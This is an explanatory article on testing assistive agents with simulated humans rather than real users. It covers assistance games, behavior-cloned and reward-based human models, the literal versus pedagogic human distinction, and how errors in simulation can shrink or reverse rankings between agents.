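# Simulated Humans and Real Users in the Evaluation of Assistive Agents

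## How assistive agents are tested, with and without people

An assistive agent is a program or robot that acts alongside a person to help with that person's task, such as a robot arm that holds a cup for someone who cannot grip it, a chatbot that changes a customer's flight, or a second player in a building game. Developers mostly test these agents with simulated humans, which are programs that take the person's place in training or testing. They then use an agent's score with the simulated human to predict its score with real users. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how the test works.

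In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a helper for Minecraft, a video game in which players make structures out of blocks. The human player sees the plan of a house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The helper moves around the same plot and can place and break blocks as the player can, but it never receives the blueprint, so it has to guess the house from what the player does. If the player outlines a rectangle on the ground, that is probably a foundation, and the helper can dig it out. If the player breaks a block that the helper has just put on top of a wall, the wall is probably too tall. The helper needs to know much less about the plan to dig than to add the last decorations. The plot measures 11 by 10 by 10 cells, yet Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals above 10<sup>400</sup>, so the helper cannot check them one by one.

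### The assistance game

Researchers model this situation as an assistance game, a two-player game with one shared reward whose content only the human knows at the start. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, analyzed an early form of it, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two-player definition on which later work builds. With the house as the example, the game consists of:

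- a set of states $S$: where the blocks and the two players are;
- two action sets, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the agent (the R stands for "robot"): move, place, break, or do nothing;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of goal parameters, of which one, $\theta$, holds for the whole episode: the blueprint;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive;
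- a starting distribution over states and goals, known to both players, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

The reward in the Minecraft game is based on an edit distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current plot into the finished house. The reward for each step is the decrease in this distance, $d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$, so a correct block gives +1 and a wrong one gives −1, whoever places it.

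A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The human policy $\pi_H$ depends on the state and the goal. The assistant policy $\pi_R$ cannot depend on the goal and works from the history of play instead. Together they have a joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the shared reward that both players receive at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over goals, starting states and randomness in both players' choices. Because $J$ depends on both players, an assistive agent can be scored only with a particular partner, and its score can change with the partner even if the agent stays the same. For a fixed human policy, the best response is the assistant policy that maximizes $J$, and it may not be a best response to a different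 human policy.

People also respond to the agent. When a person and a robot receive the same reward, the person has a reason to teach, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with every value of $\theta$ equally likely would learn from this only that $\theta$ is above one half, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but a robot that takes the mixed pair as a sign that the person values the two kinds about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. A simulated human that acts as though it were alone never gives up reward to teach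 the robot.

Fern and Tadepalli treat the person as a fixed policy that forms part of the environment. Most tests with a simulated human do the same. The simulated human may react to the agent's last move, but it will not adapt its way of playing to the agent over time unless its designer built in some form of learning.

### One pass through an evaluation

To score an assistant policy, researchers play the game many times and average. In the Minecraft case, one episode runs like this:

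1. The test program draws a house at random from a set that played no part in training.
2. The human policy picks an action from the current state and the blueprint. The helper picks one from the history of play.
3. The game carries out both actions and pays the shared reward.
4. Both players see the new state and choose again, until the house is complete or time runs out.
5. The program records how much of the house the pair completed, how many place and break actions the human needed, and how much of the house the helper built.

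Laidlaw and colleagues ran 1,000 such episodes for each of their main comparisons. They also had the simulated human build alone as a baseline. Compared with this baseline, a useful helper lets the pair finish at least as much of the house with fewer human actions. Total reward alone would not show this, because a fast builder with an idle helper can also earn a high return.

In other versions of the game, the players alternate. In Fern and Tadepalli's doorman example, a person crosses a grid of rooms toward a destination unknown to the assistant, which tries to open the right door before each move. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and robot also take turns, and the robot revises its belief about the goal after every human action. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in a goal is proportional to the old belief times $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the probability that a person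 with that goal would have acted that way. If a person is four times as likely to place a certain block under one blueprint as under another, placing it multiplies the odds of the first blueprint against the second by four. Because the calculation uses a human policy, an agent that works this way must assume something about how people act before it can learn from what they do.

Conversations fit the same loop. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a user simulator (a language model that plays the user in a conversation) receives instructions, such as to return an order. The agent talks with it and changes records through software tools. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that, to pass, the final database must match the one correct outcome and the agent's messages must contain the information that the instructions ask for. The instructions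 act as the hidden goal and the messages as actions.

Testing an assistant's help requires a partner who can act on it, so recordings of real people cannot replace the live partner in this loop. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about assistants that watch someone cook and give advice. A recorded cook does the same thing next whatever the assistant says, so a warning that would have prevented a live cook's mistake has no effect.

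### Where the simulated human enters

A program can replace the person an agent trains with, the person it is tested with, or the person who judges its quality. Which of these people the program replaces affects what a score means.

A training partner supplies the human's actions in the episodes from which the agent learns. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the human policy fixed while training the agent, which turns the two-player game into a one-player problem with hidden information. The learning algorithm then searches for a best response to that policy, so the training reflects real people only to the extent that the policy resembles them.

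An assistive agent is scored on episodes it plays with a test partner. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used different partners for training and testing. They recorded pairs of people playing a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and divided the recordings into two parts. From each part they made a simulated human by behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a recorded person took in each state. They used one clone as a training partner and the other, called the human proxy, as a stand-in for a real person at test time.

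A judge rates the agent's help. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish user simulators that produce the user's side of a conversation from those that rate the agent, and note that benchmarks use language models for both. The two jobs require different abilities, so a program could write convincing customer messages and still give every agent high marks.

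One program can fill all of these roles. In the cooking environment of Zheng and colleagues, a language model plays the novice cook in both the assistant's training and its test. The simulated cook also affects the scoring, because an assistant can earn credit for catching an error when the cook accepts its diagnosis. Separate language models grade the quality of the conversation.

### Why researchers simulate people, and what people add

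The main reason for using simulated humans is the number of episodes needed. The Minecraft game runs in a purpose-built simulator at about 100 times the speed of Minecraft itself. To tune just one of the competing helpers, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for 100 episodes each, then ran the best 20 for another 1,000 episodes each, a total of 74,000 episodes before the final comparison. In their human study, 16 participants each built a house five times, for a total of 80 builds.

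Simulated people also make tests repeatable. Zheng and colleagues can make the simulated cook forget the same step at the same point in a recipe for every assistant, whereas a volunteer asked to forget a step would no longer be making a real mistake. Simulation is also safer, because a half-trained robot that swings its arm too fast cannot hurt a simulated patient.

Unlike a fixed program, real participants adapt to both the task and the agent. Someone building the same house for the fifth time is quicker than on the first attempt, whatever the helper does, and may also be tired or bored. Laidlaw and colleagues treated the first build as practice and varied the order of the remaining four (alone, with each of two trained helpers, and with an expert human) using a Latin square, which puts each condition equally often in each position. This balances the effects of practice and fatigue across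 conditions but does not remove them.

After each build with a helper, participants also rated its helpfulness on a five-point scale and said whether it had understood their intentions. Zhou and colleagues gave participants a survey with separate answers for "the agent correctly refused because of company policy" and "the agent failed", a distinction that a pass-or-fail check of the database can miss.

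### Wrong score, smaller gap, wrong winner

Simulated and real results can disagree in several ways. The invented scores below are success rates, in percent, for two agents, A and B. The top row shows their scores with a simulated human, and each row under it shows a different possible outcome with real people.

| | Agent A | Agent B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human | 80 | 60 | +20 |
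| Real people: level error only | 65 | 45 | +20 |
| Real people: shrinkage | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| Real people: reversal | 55 | 62 | −7 |

A level error means simulation gives an agent the wrong score. In the second row, both scores are 15 points too high, but the difference between the agents is exactly right. Shrinkage means the agent that wins in simulation also wins with real people, but by less. Reversal means it loses with real people.

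An agent's error is its simulated score minus its real score. The simulated gap between A and B differs from the real gap by A's error minus B's error. Equal errors cancel, however large they are, so the gap shrinks or reverses only when the errors differ. In this example, it reverses only if A's error exceeds B's by more than 20 points. A developer choosing between A and B can therefore tolerate large errors if they are similar, but a hospital deciding whether A is good enough to use at all needs A's own error to be small.

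Seshadri and colleagues use the word "miscalibration" for something close to level error. They sort tasks into difficulty levels and compute $\sum_i w_i \, |s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}|$, where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human task completions at that level. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a simulator that scores an agent 10 points too high at levels with half the completions and 10 points too low at the rest has an error of 10, even though it gets the average right. The measure describes only one agent, so it cannot reveal shrinkage or reversal, which need at least two.

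### Circular tests and paired studies

A circular test scores an agent with the same simulated human it trained on, or a close copy. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) called this the standard way to evaluate dialogue systems that had learned from simulated users, and objected that it amounts to testing on the training data. If an agent has learned a best response to a simulated human, no other agent can score higher with that simulated human. A high score then shows that the learning algorithm worked, but not whether the simulated human resembles real people.

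Tests with simulated users vary in how circular they are. Schatzmann and colleagues trained dialogue strategies on three user models and tested each strategy on the models it had not been trained on, but all three models came from the same set of recorded conversations. Carroll and colleagues likewise tested agents with a human proxy that was a different clone from the training partner, but both clones came from the same method and the same pool of players. They also ran a deliberately circular test, training a "gold standard" agent directly on the test proxy. Its score is informative as a ceiling because it estimates how well an agent could do if it knew its partner exactly.

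Only tests with real people can show how far a simulated score can be trusted. The cleanest test is a paired study, which runs the same agents on the same tasks with simulated and real users. Zhou and colleagues did this for all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 participants. They replaced the user simulator with people and kept the agent and scoring rule the same, so a systematic difference in results points to the users. They also collected three independent batches of human sessions on the same tasks. At least two groups of people are needed to tell whether a simulator differs from humans more than humans differ from one another.

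That comparison used only one agent, so it can show an error in the level of scores but not a reversal in the ranking of agents. It was also still partly a simulation, because real people acted on goals that the researchers supplied. The participants played customers from written instructions, just as the Minecraft players built a house chosen for them at random.

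## Why a wrong model of the human can reverse a result

Suppose a developer has to choose between two Minecraft helpers, A and B, for players of two types. Methodical players lay the foundation, then the walls, then the roof. Improvisers jump from one part of the house to another. The developer's simulated human is methodical. These are invented average scores:

| | Methodical player | Improviser |
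|---|---|---|
| Helper A | 10 | 2 |
| Helper B | 7 | 6 |

Helper A is designed for a fixed building order, so it scores 10 points with methodical players but only 2 with improvisers. Helper B relies less on the order and scores 7 and 6. In a simulation where every player is methodical, A scores 3 points higher. If a share $p$ of real players are improvisers, A averages $10 - 8p$ and B averages $7 - p$, so B does better once $p$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

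With 20% improvisers, A still wins, 8.4 to 6.8, but its lead has shrunk from 3 points to 1.6. With 60%, B wins by 6.4 to 5.2. In both cases the simulated human is a perfect copy of some real players, but the share of players it fails to represent determines whether A's lead shrinks or reverses. The threshold of 3/7 is 3/(3 + 4), where 3 is A's lead with methodical players and 4 is B's lead with improvisers. A test with only methodical players measures A's lead but does not measure B's lead with improvisers or their share, $p$.

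Training can widen the gap, because an agent trained to be a best response to a methodical player is rewarded for exploiting every habit of that player and is not penalized if this makes it useless to an improviser.

### How much a small error can cost

A simulated human might instead differ slightly from every real person. A standard bound limits how much this error can change a score. It measures the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. Suppose the distance between the distributions of the simulated and the real person's next action is at most $e$ after every possible history of play, and each step gives a reward between 0 and $R$.

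Imagine two episodes with the same helper, the same house and matched random draws, one with the simulated human and one with the real person. As long as the episodes have been identical, the two humans choose different actions at the next step with probability at most $e$. The probability that the episodes have split by step $t$ is therefore at most $te$. Until they split, they pay the same rewards, and afterwards the rewards differ by at most $R$ per step. Adding this up over $T$ steps, without discounting, gives:

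$$|J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} R\,t\,e = R\,e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 400$, the bound is $802R$, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is $400R$. To guarantee an error of at most 5% of the maximum, $e$ would have to be about 0.00025. Comparing two agents is harder still, because the simulation may overestimate one agent's return and underestimate the other's. The bound therefore rules out a reversal only if the simulated gap is more than twice the bound.

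Part of the problem is the shortcut $te$, which exceeds 1 after 100 steps. Replacing it with the exact limit on the probability of a split, $1 - (1 - e)^t$, lowers the bound to about $303R$, still three quarters of the maximum.

Accounting for the effect of a different action improves the bound more. The bound allows for one different action ruining every later reward, but a player who misplaces a block can usually break it a moment later. If a single different action changes the expected return from that point on by at most $C$, the bound becomes $e\,T\,C$. With $C = 10R$, the bound is $40R$, a tenth of the maximum. However, $C$ can be large for a helper that infers goals, because one odd block may lead it to infer that the player wants a different house.

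The bound can also use the average error over the situations that come up, instead of the worst error anywhere. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) draws this distinction for programs that infer a person's reward. A simulated human's errors, however large, do not affect the score if they occur only in situations that never arise. But the helper influences which situations arise, so a small average error with one helper does not guarantee a small error with another.

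### Literal and pedagogic people

People differ in whether they simply do a task or also try to teach it, which matters to any agent that infers goals from actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a robot gets this wrong. They define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- A literal human acts only to achieve the objective.
- A literal robot infers the objective on the assumption that the human is literal.
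- A pedagogic human acts to teach the objective to a literal robot.
- A pedagogic robot infers the objective on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and must work out whether they may also walk on the grass by watching someone walk to a goal. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence.

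Milli and Dragan build the four definitions by recursion. They start with a literal human policy $H_0$ and alternate between robot and human:

$$R_k = \mathbf{BR}(H_k), \qquad H_{k+1} = \mathbf{IR}(R_k)$$

$\mathbf{BR}$ is the robot's best response. $\mathbf{IR}$ is the human's "improving response", which only has to do at least as well with robot $R_k$ as the human's previous policy $H_k$ did. People can therefore be far from optimal, as long as trying to teach does not make things worse. $R_0$ is the literal robot, $H_1$ the pedagogic human and $R_1$ the pedagogic robot.

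Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff that human and robot share, which can be their return or the accuracy of the robot's inference. In any game with a shared payoff, the four pairs rank as follows, from lowest to highest:

$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0)$.
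2. $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$, so $U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0)$.
3. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so $U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$.

The scores of helpers A and B follow this pattern. If A is the pedagogic robot, B is the literal robot, and the simulated human is pedagogic, the scores from lowest to highest are 2, 6, 7 and 10. The literal robot's two scores always lie between the pedagogic robot's two, so its worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. Milli and Dragan therefore call the literal robot more robust.

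A designer cannot choose a robot from the ranking alone, because it does not show the size of the loss from each mistake. Suppose the four payoffs, in the same order, were 1.9, 2, 3 and 10. They satisfy the theorem, but choosing the literal robot for pedagogic people loses 7 points, while choosing the pedagogic robot for literal people loses only 0.1. The pedagogic robot would then be the better choice unless more than 98% of people were literal.

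### The test on human demonstrations

To test the ranking, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus Doing*. The demonstrations came from 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, though Ho and colleagues excluded two participants because of missing data. Each participant moved through a grid of colored tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions, and each participant played a round with each.

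All participants knew which colors were safe. Half just played for points, at two cents a point. The others also knew that an observer would watch their moves and then use what the moves revealed on a different grid, and that the observer's points would add to their own bonus. These participants took detours across several safe colors and sometimes looped back and forth over them, which loses no points and shows the observer that the tiles are safe.

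The robots only had to watch and then guess the reward function, so recordings were enough. Both robots used Bayes' rule, but with different models of the human. In the literal model, an action is more probable the more future reward it leads to. The pedagogic model adds a bonus for actions that raise the probability a literal robot assigns to the true reward function. Milli and Dragan scored each robot by how often its most probable reward function was correct. Random guessing would be correct one time in eight.

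Milli and Dragan first generated demonstrations from the two models. With simulated pedagogic people, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot, as the theorem predicts. With the real people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. They show these accuracies in a bar chart without stating the numbers.

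This is weak evidence of a reversal. The winner changed, but the data are compatible with a small advantage for either robot among people who teach. The clear advantage in simulation seems not to have carried over. Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whichever kind of person it faces, but a statistically insignificant difference can't support a conclusion that strong. The participants were also teaching another person, on one small grid, and might teach a robot differently.

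The one significant difference was that the literal robot did better with pedagogic people than the pedagogic robot did with literal people. This agrees with the theorem, but the comparison changes both the robot and the people, and a designer can usually choose only the robot.

### Why the pedagogic robot lost its advantage

Milli and Dragan suspected that people asked to teach do so only part of the time. They checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model better described each participant. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach.

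They then simulated a population in which 70% of people were pedagogic and the rest literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In another simulation, each person switched between teaching and simply playing from step to step. The best single estimate for the whole group was that people taught on half the steps, and the pedagogic robot scored 97% when every simulated person had this rate. When each simulated person instead had the rate estimated for one real participant, the robot's score fell to 90%. These individual estimates clustered toward high and low values, so a simulated human who taught on half the steps resembled few of the real people and made the pedagogic robot look more accurate than the varied group did.

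Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explains only part of the result, and they attribute the rest to other, unidentified ways in which people depart from the model. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still beat the literal robot with people who teach, but it did not do so with real people.

The model is one possible source. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) chose its settings so that simulated paths looked similar to human ones. The same study gives a reason not to dismiss pedagogic interpretation in general. It showed the recorded demonstrations to new participants, told some of them that the player was trying to teach, and asked which colors were safe. Being told this raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14. The gain was small, but the study found no sign that it depended on whether the player had actually been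 teaching. Unlike the pedagogic robot, human observers apparently did not do worse when they assumed a teacher and there was none.

If people vary, a robot could try to learn how each one teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, criticized existing robots for assuming that the human uses a single interaction strategy. Milli and Dragan tried a simpler fix, which was to give the pedagogic robot the model that mixes teaching and playing. This model predicted people's actions far better than a model of pure teaching or pure playing, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

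Later work has mostly extended this result to other mistakes about people. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, used it to argue that robots should treat people's choices as roughly rational for the reward they want, even when people may be teaching. She also simulated people who could either switch a robot off or correct its movement. That choice is informative if people make it deliberately. Robots that assumed it was deliberate lost a lot of reward when the simulated person chose at random. Even assuming the right degree of deliberateness did not always give the lowest loss.

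*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the effect of a wrong model of the human with the effect of irrational behavior itself, again with simulated people. Short-sightedness and other biases sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. The robot's inferences were much worse when it wrongly assumed that a biased person was nearly rational than when it knew about the biases.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) looks at robots that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of cashews, a robot that thinks the cashews were on the shelf will conclude that the shopper prefers peanuts. At worst, mistakes like this push the robot toward the opposite of the true reward, but some provably make no difference on average.

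### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan's failed repair is surprising, since a model that predicts actions better ought to help a robot infer goals. They constructed a small example to show that it need not. A person has one of two goals and can take three actions, and two models, M and N, disagree only about what someone with goal 2 does:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
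| Goal 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal 2, model M | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal 2, model N | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The data contain nine actions. With goal 1, people took action 1 twice and action 2 once. With goal 2, they took action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Model M matches these frequencies exactly, and the data are four times as probable under M as under N.

For inferring the goal, only action 2 matters, because action 1 always means goal 1 and action 3 always means goal 2. A robot that starts with even odds and uses M learns nothing from action 2. With N, it gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Two of the three people who took action 2 did have goal 2, so N gives the correct goals a joint probability of $1/3 \times 2/3 \times 2/3 \approx 0.148$, compared with $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$ for M. (The paper prints $(1/3)(2/3)^3$ for N, which would make M the winner, but its own tables give the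 figure used here.)

The example also depends on the robot's mistaken starting odds, which are even although Goal 2 accounts for six of the nine records. N's error about actions happens to compensate for this error about goals. If the robot started with the correct odds of two to one, M would win by 0.148 to 0.128.

Much of what makes people's behavior predictable has nothing to do with their goals. A simulated builder could reproduce people's walking speed and pauses perfectly, and so score well on prediction, yet be wrong about which block people place when they want a taller wall. A model that predicted the block correctly but not the pauses could help a robot more.

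Hong and colleagues are more optimistic about improving human models. They prove that when actions are continuous, a human policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on changing the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in that way. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the model's average error in the situations the person visits. Roughly, the condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. In their tests on grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with simulated biases and with human demonstrations, small model errors also did not cause large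 reward errors.

Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem shows only that a better model lowers the upper bound on the error in that reward. Within that bound, a model that predicts the human better can still infer the reward less accurately, as in Milli and Dragan's example. The theorem also doesn't cover the quality of the help that follows. They point out that in some environments, a small error in the reward can cause a large loss of performance.

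## How simulated humans are built and how well they match recorded behavior

Some developers build simulated humans by writing rules, some by assuming a goal and computing how to reach it, and others by starting from recordings of people or from a language model trained on human text. The choice of method affects which human habits the program reproduces.

### Rules and assumed rewards

A scripted human checks the state of the game at each step and takes the action its designer's rules prescribe. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) wrote scripts for the cooking game Overcooked, each with a strong habit. One carries onions to the pot whenever it can, and another keeps putting dishes on the counters. When a script cannot do its task, for example because every pot is full, it walks to a random empty square.

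Scripts take little work to write and are easy to understand, but they contain only the habits their designer thought of. A real cook who finds every pot full, for example, would probably fetch a dish instead of wandering around. Yu and colleagues wanted extreme test partners, and they confirmed that the scripts behaved differently from the partners their agent had trained with. That check compared only programs, so it does not show whether any person plays like the scripts.

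A reward-based human model needs no recordings either. Its inputs are the rules of the game and an assumed reward function. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The most common version then picks actions by the Boltzmann formula:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\alpha)}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are. Suppose a builder can place a wall block ($Q = 2$), walk to the other side of the house ($Q = 1$) or wait ($Q = 0$). With $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the builder places the block 98% of the time, and with $\alpha = 10$ the three options are almost equally likely.

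For their Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two reward-based builders to work alone. One used PPO, a trial-and-error learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes its behavior approximate the Boltzmann formula. The other used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Both built much faster than people.

One reason may be that people pause. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that human Overcooked players wait on about 55% of time steps, while a near-optimal agent never waits. A higher temperature would slow a reward-based model, but partly by making it place more wrong blocks rather than stop to look at the blueprint.

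Designers can also change the assumed reward. Yu and colleagues gave simulated cooks random bonuses and penalties for events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, then trained a policy for each set. A cook that loses points for handling onions may learn to make tomato soup even where onion soup is quicker.

They also prove that some reward function fits any fixed way of playing. The idea is to run the Boltzmann formula backwards. If $a^*$ is the person's most likely action in state $s$, then

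$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi_H(a \mid s)}{\pi_H(a^* \mid s)}$$

so the observed probabilities fix the differences in $Q$, and from these one can construct a reward. The proof leaves one number per state free, which means that many rewards fit the same behavior. It also covers only people who do not adapt to their partner. The theorem shows that the family is flexible enough, but it gives a designer no help in finding the rewards that real cooks have.

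### Cloning recorded play

In behavior cloning, a neural network reads a state and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ recorded pairs of states and actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_H(a_i \mid s_i)$$

An action adds 0.69 to the sum if the clone gave it a probability of one half, and 6.9 if the clone gave it a probability of one in a thousand. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the sum. After training, the clone plays by choosing each action at random according to its predicted probabilities.

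Laidlaw and colleagues trained their clones on 18 house-building episodes from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half the episodes, the person built alone. In the other half, an experienced player who could not see the blueprint helped. The network also received the person's previous action and kept a memory of earlier steps, so in principle it could infer the current player's skill. Removing the previous action from the inputs raised cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.40.

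Clones typically fail through compounding error. The network trains only on states that people reached, but when it plays, its own actions produce the next state. If it puts a block in an odd place, the house no longer looks like anything in the recordings, so its next prediction is likely to be worse and may take the house even further from them.

### Planning with a clone as a guide

Search can keep a clone on course. Laidlaw and colleagues used a method called piKL, which looks ahead through possible moves and scores them by both their reward and how human they look. At each point in the search, it follows the action with the highest value of

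$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the search's current estimate of future reward, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action. The second term favors actions to which the clone assigns high probability, and it shrinks for each action as the search tries it more often. A larger $c$ keeps the builder closer to the clone and puts less weight on estimated reward.

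The method needs both recordings and an assumed reward, so faults in either can affect the simulated human. In the Minecraft version, the search also assumes that the other player does nothing. The simulated builder reacts to blocks that a helper has placed, but it never plans to leave a wall for the helper to finish.

### Eight human models compared

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two reward-based models with three clones, one trained on the solo episodes, one on the episodes with a helper, and one on both. They also made a piKL version of each clone. They measured how well each model predicted the recorded actions, using cross-validation to test the clones and piKL models on episodes they had not trained on. Each model then built 1,000 houses alone.

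| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Clone, helper data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Clone, combined data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, helper data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
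| piKL, combined data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| People | – | – | 80% |

If these values use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the combined clone assigned the recorded actions a typical probability of about 15%, compared with about five in a million for the PPO model. A uniform distribution over all of the game's roughly 20,000 actions would have a cross-entropy of 9.9, which is better than PPO's, even though most of those actions are impossible in any given state.

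The combined clone predicts single actions best, but in 10 minutes it builds only about half as much as people do. After 20 minutes it has finished 71% of the house, compared with 95% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect compounding errors. Cross-entropy cannot detect these because it is calculated only on states that people reached, whether or not the clone would have reached them playing alone.

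A clone can also have a low loss without making progress on the task, because the loss averages over all actions and the most frequent ones may matter least. Yang and colleagues found an extreme case in Overcooked. A clone trained from scratch delivered no soup in any of five test kitchens, yet its cross-entropy was almost the same as that of clones that started from the network weights of a near-optimal agent and did complete orders. The failed clone's loss was low mostly because it assigned too much probability to waiting.

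A model can lower its loss without learning anything about cooking. Overcooked has six actions, so a uniform guess has a cross-entropy of 1.79. If people wait 55% of the time and use the other actions equally often, a model that ignores the kitchen and always assigns 55% to waiting and 9% to each other action lowers this to 1.41. Yang and colleagues took their training data from a simulated human, however, so their result shows that a low loss can hide a poor model, but not how often this happens with recordings of people.

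The piKL models are slightly less accurate but build at much closer to human speed. Their speed depends on $c$, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 30 partly because that value matched human building speed. The 75% in the table is therefore not an independent prediction. With $c = 10$, the combined piKL model finished 82% of the house in 10 minutes and had a cross-entropy of 2.28 on solo builders. With $c = 50$, it finished 65% and had a cross-entropy of 1.91. The human benchmark comes from only nine recorded episodes of people building alone.

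They then trained a helper with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. Helpers trained with piKL partners did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based partners did worst. This test was partly circular because three of the eight test partners were piKL models and six came from the same 18 recordings. The later trial with real players included only the helper trained with the combined piKL model, so it could not show whether another human model would have produced a better helper.

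### One clone and many kinds of player

A clone trained on everyone's recordings can also miss the differences between people. If half the players in a ring-shaped kitchen always walk clockwise and half always walk counterclockwise, a clone without memory gives each direction a probability of one half at every step. It therefore keeps turning around, which no player does. Memory helps only if the network learns to use it to tell the players apart.

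Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps in the Overcooked clones that Carroll and colleagues had built from recorded play. For each game, they computed the share of onions a player had put in the pots and the share of soups that player had delivered. A player who did all the cooking and none of the delivering would score 100% and 0%. They plotted these shares for human and cloned games in three kitchens, and the clones' games fell in a narrow part of the area that the human games covered.

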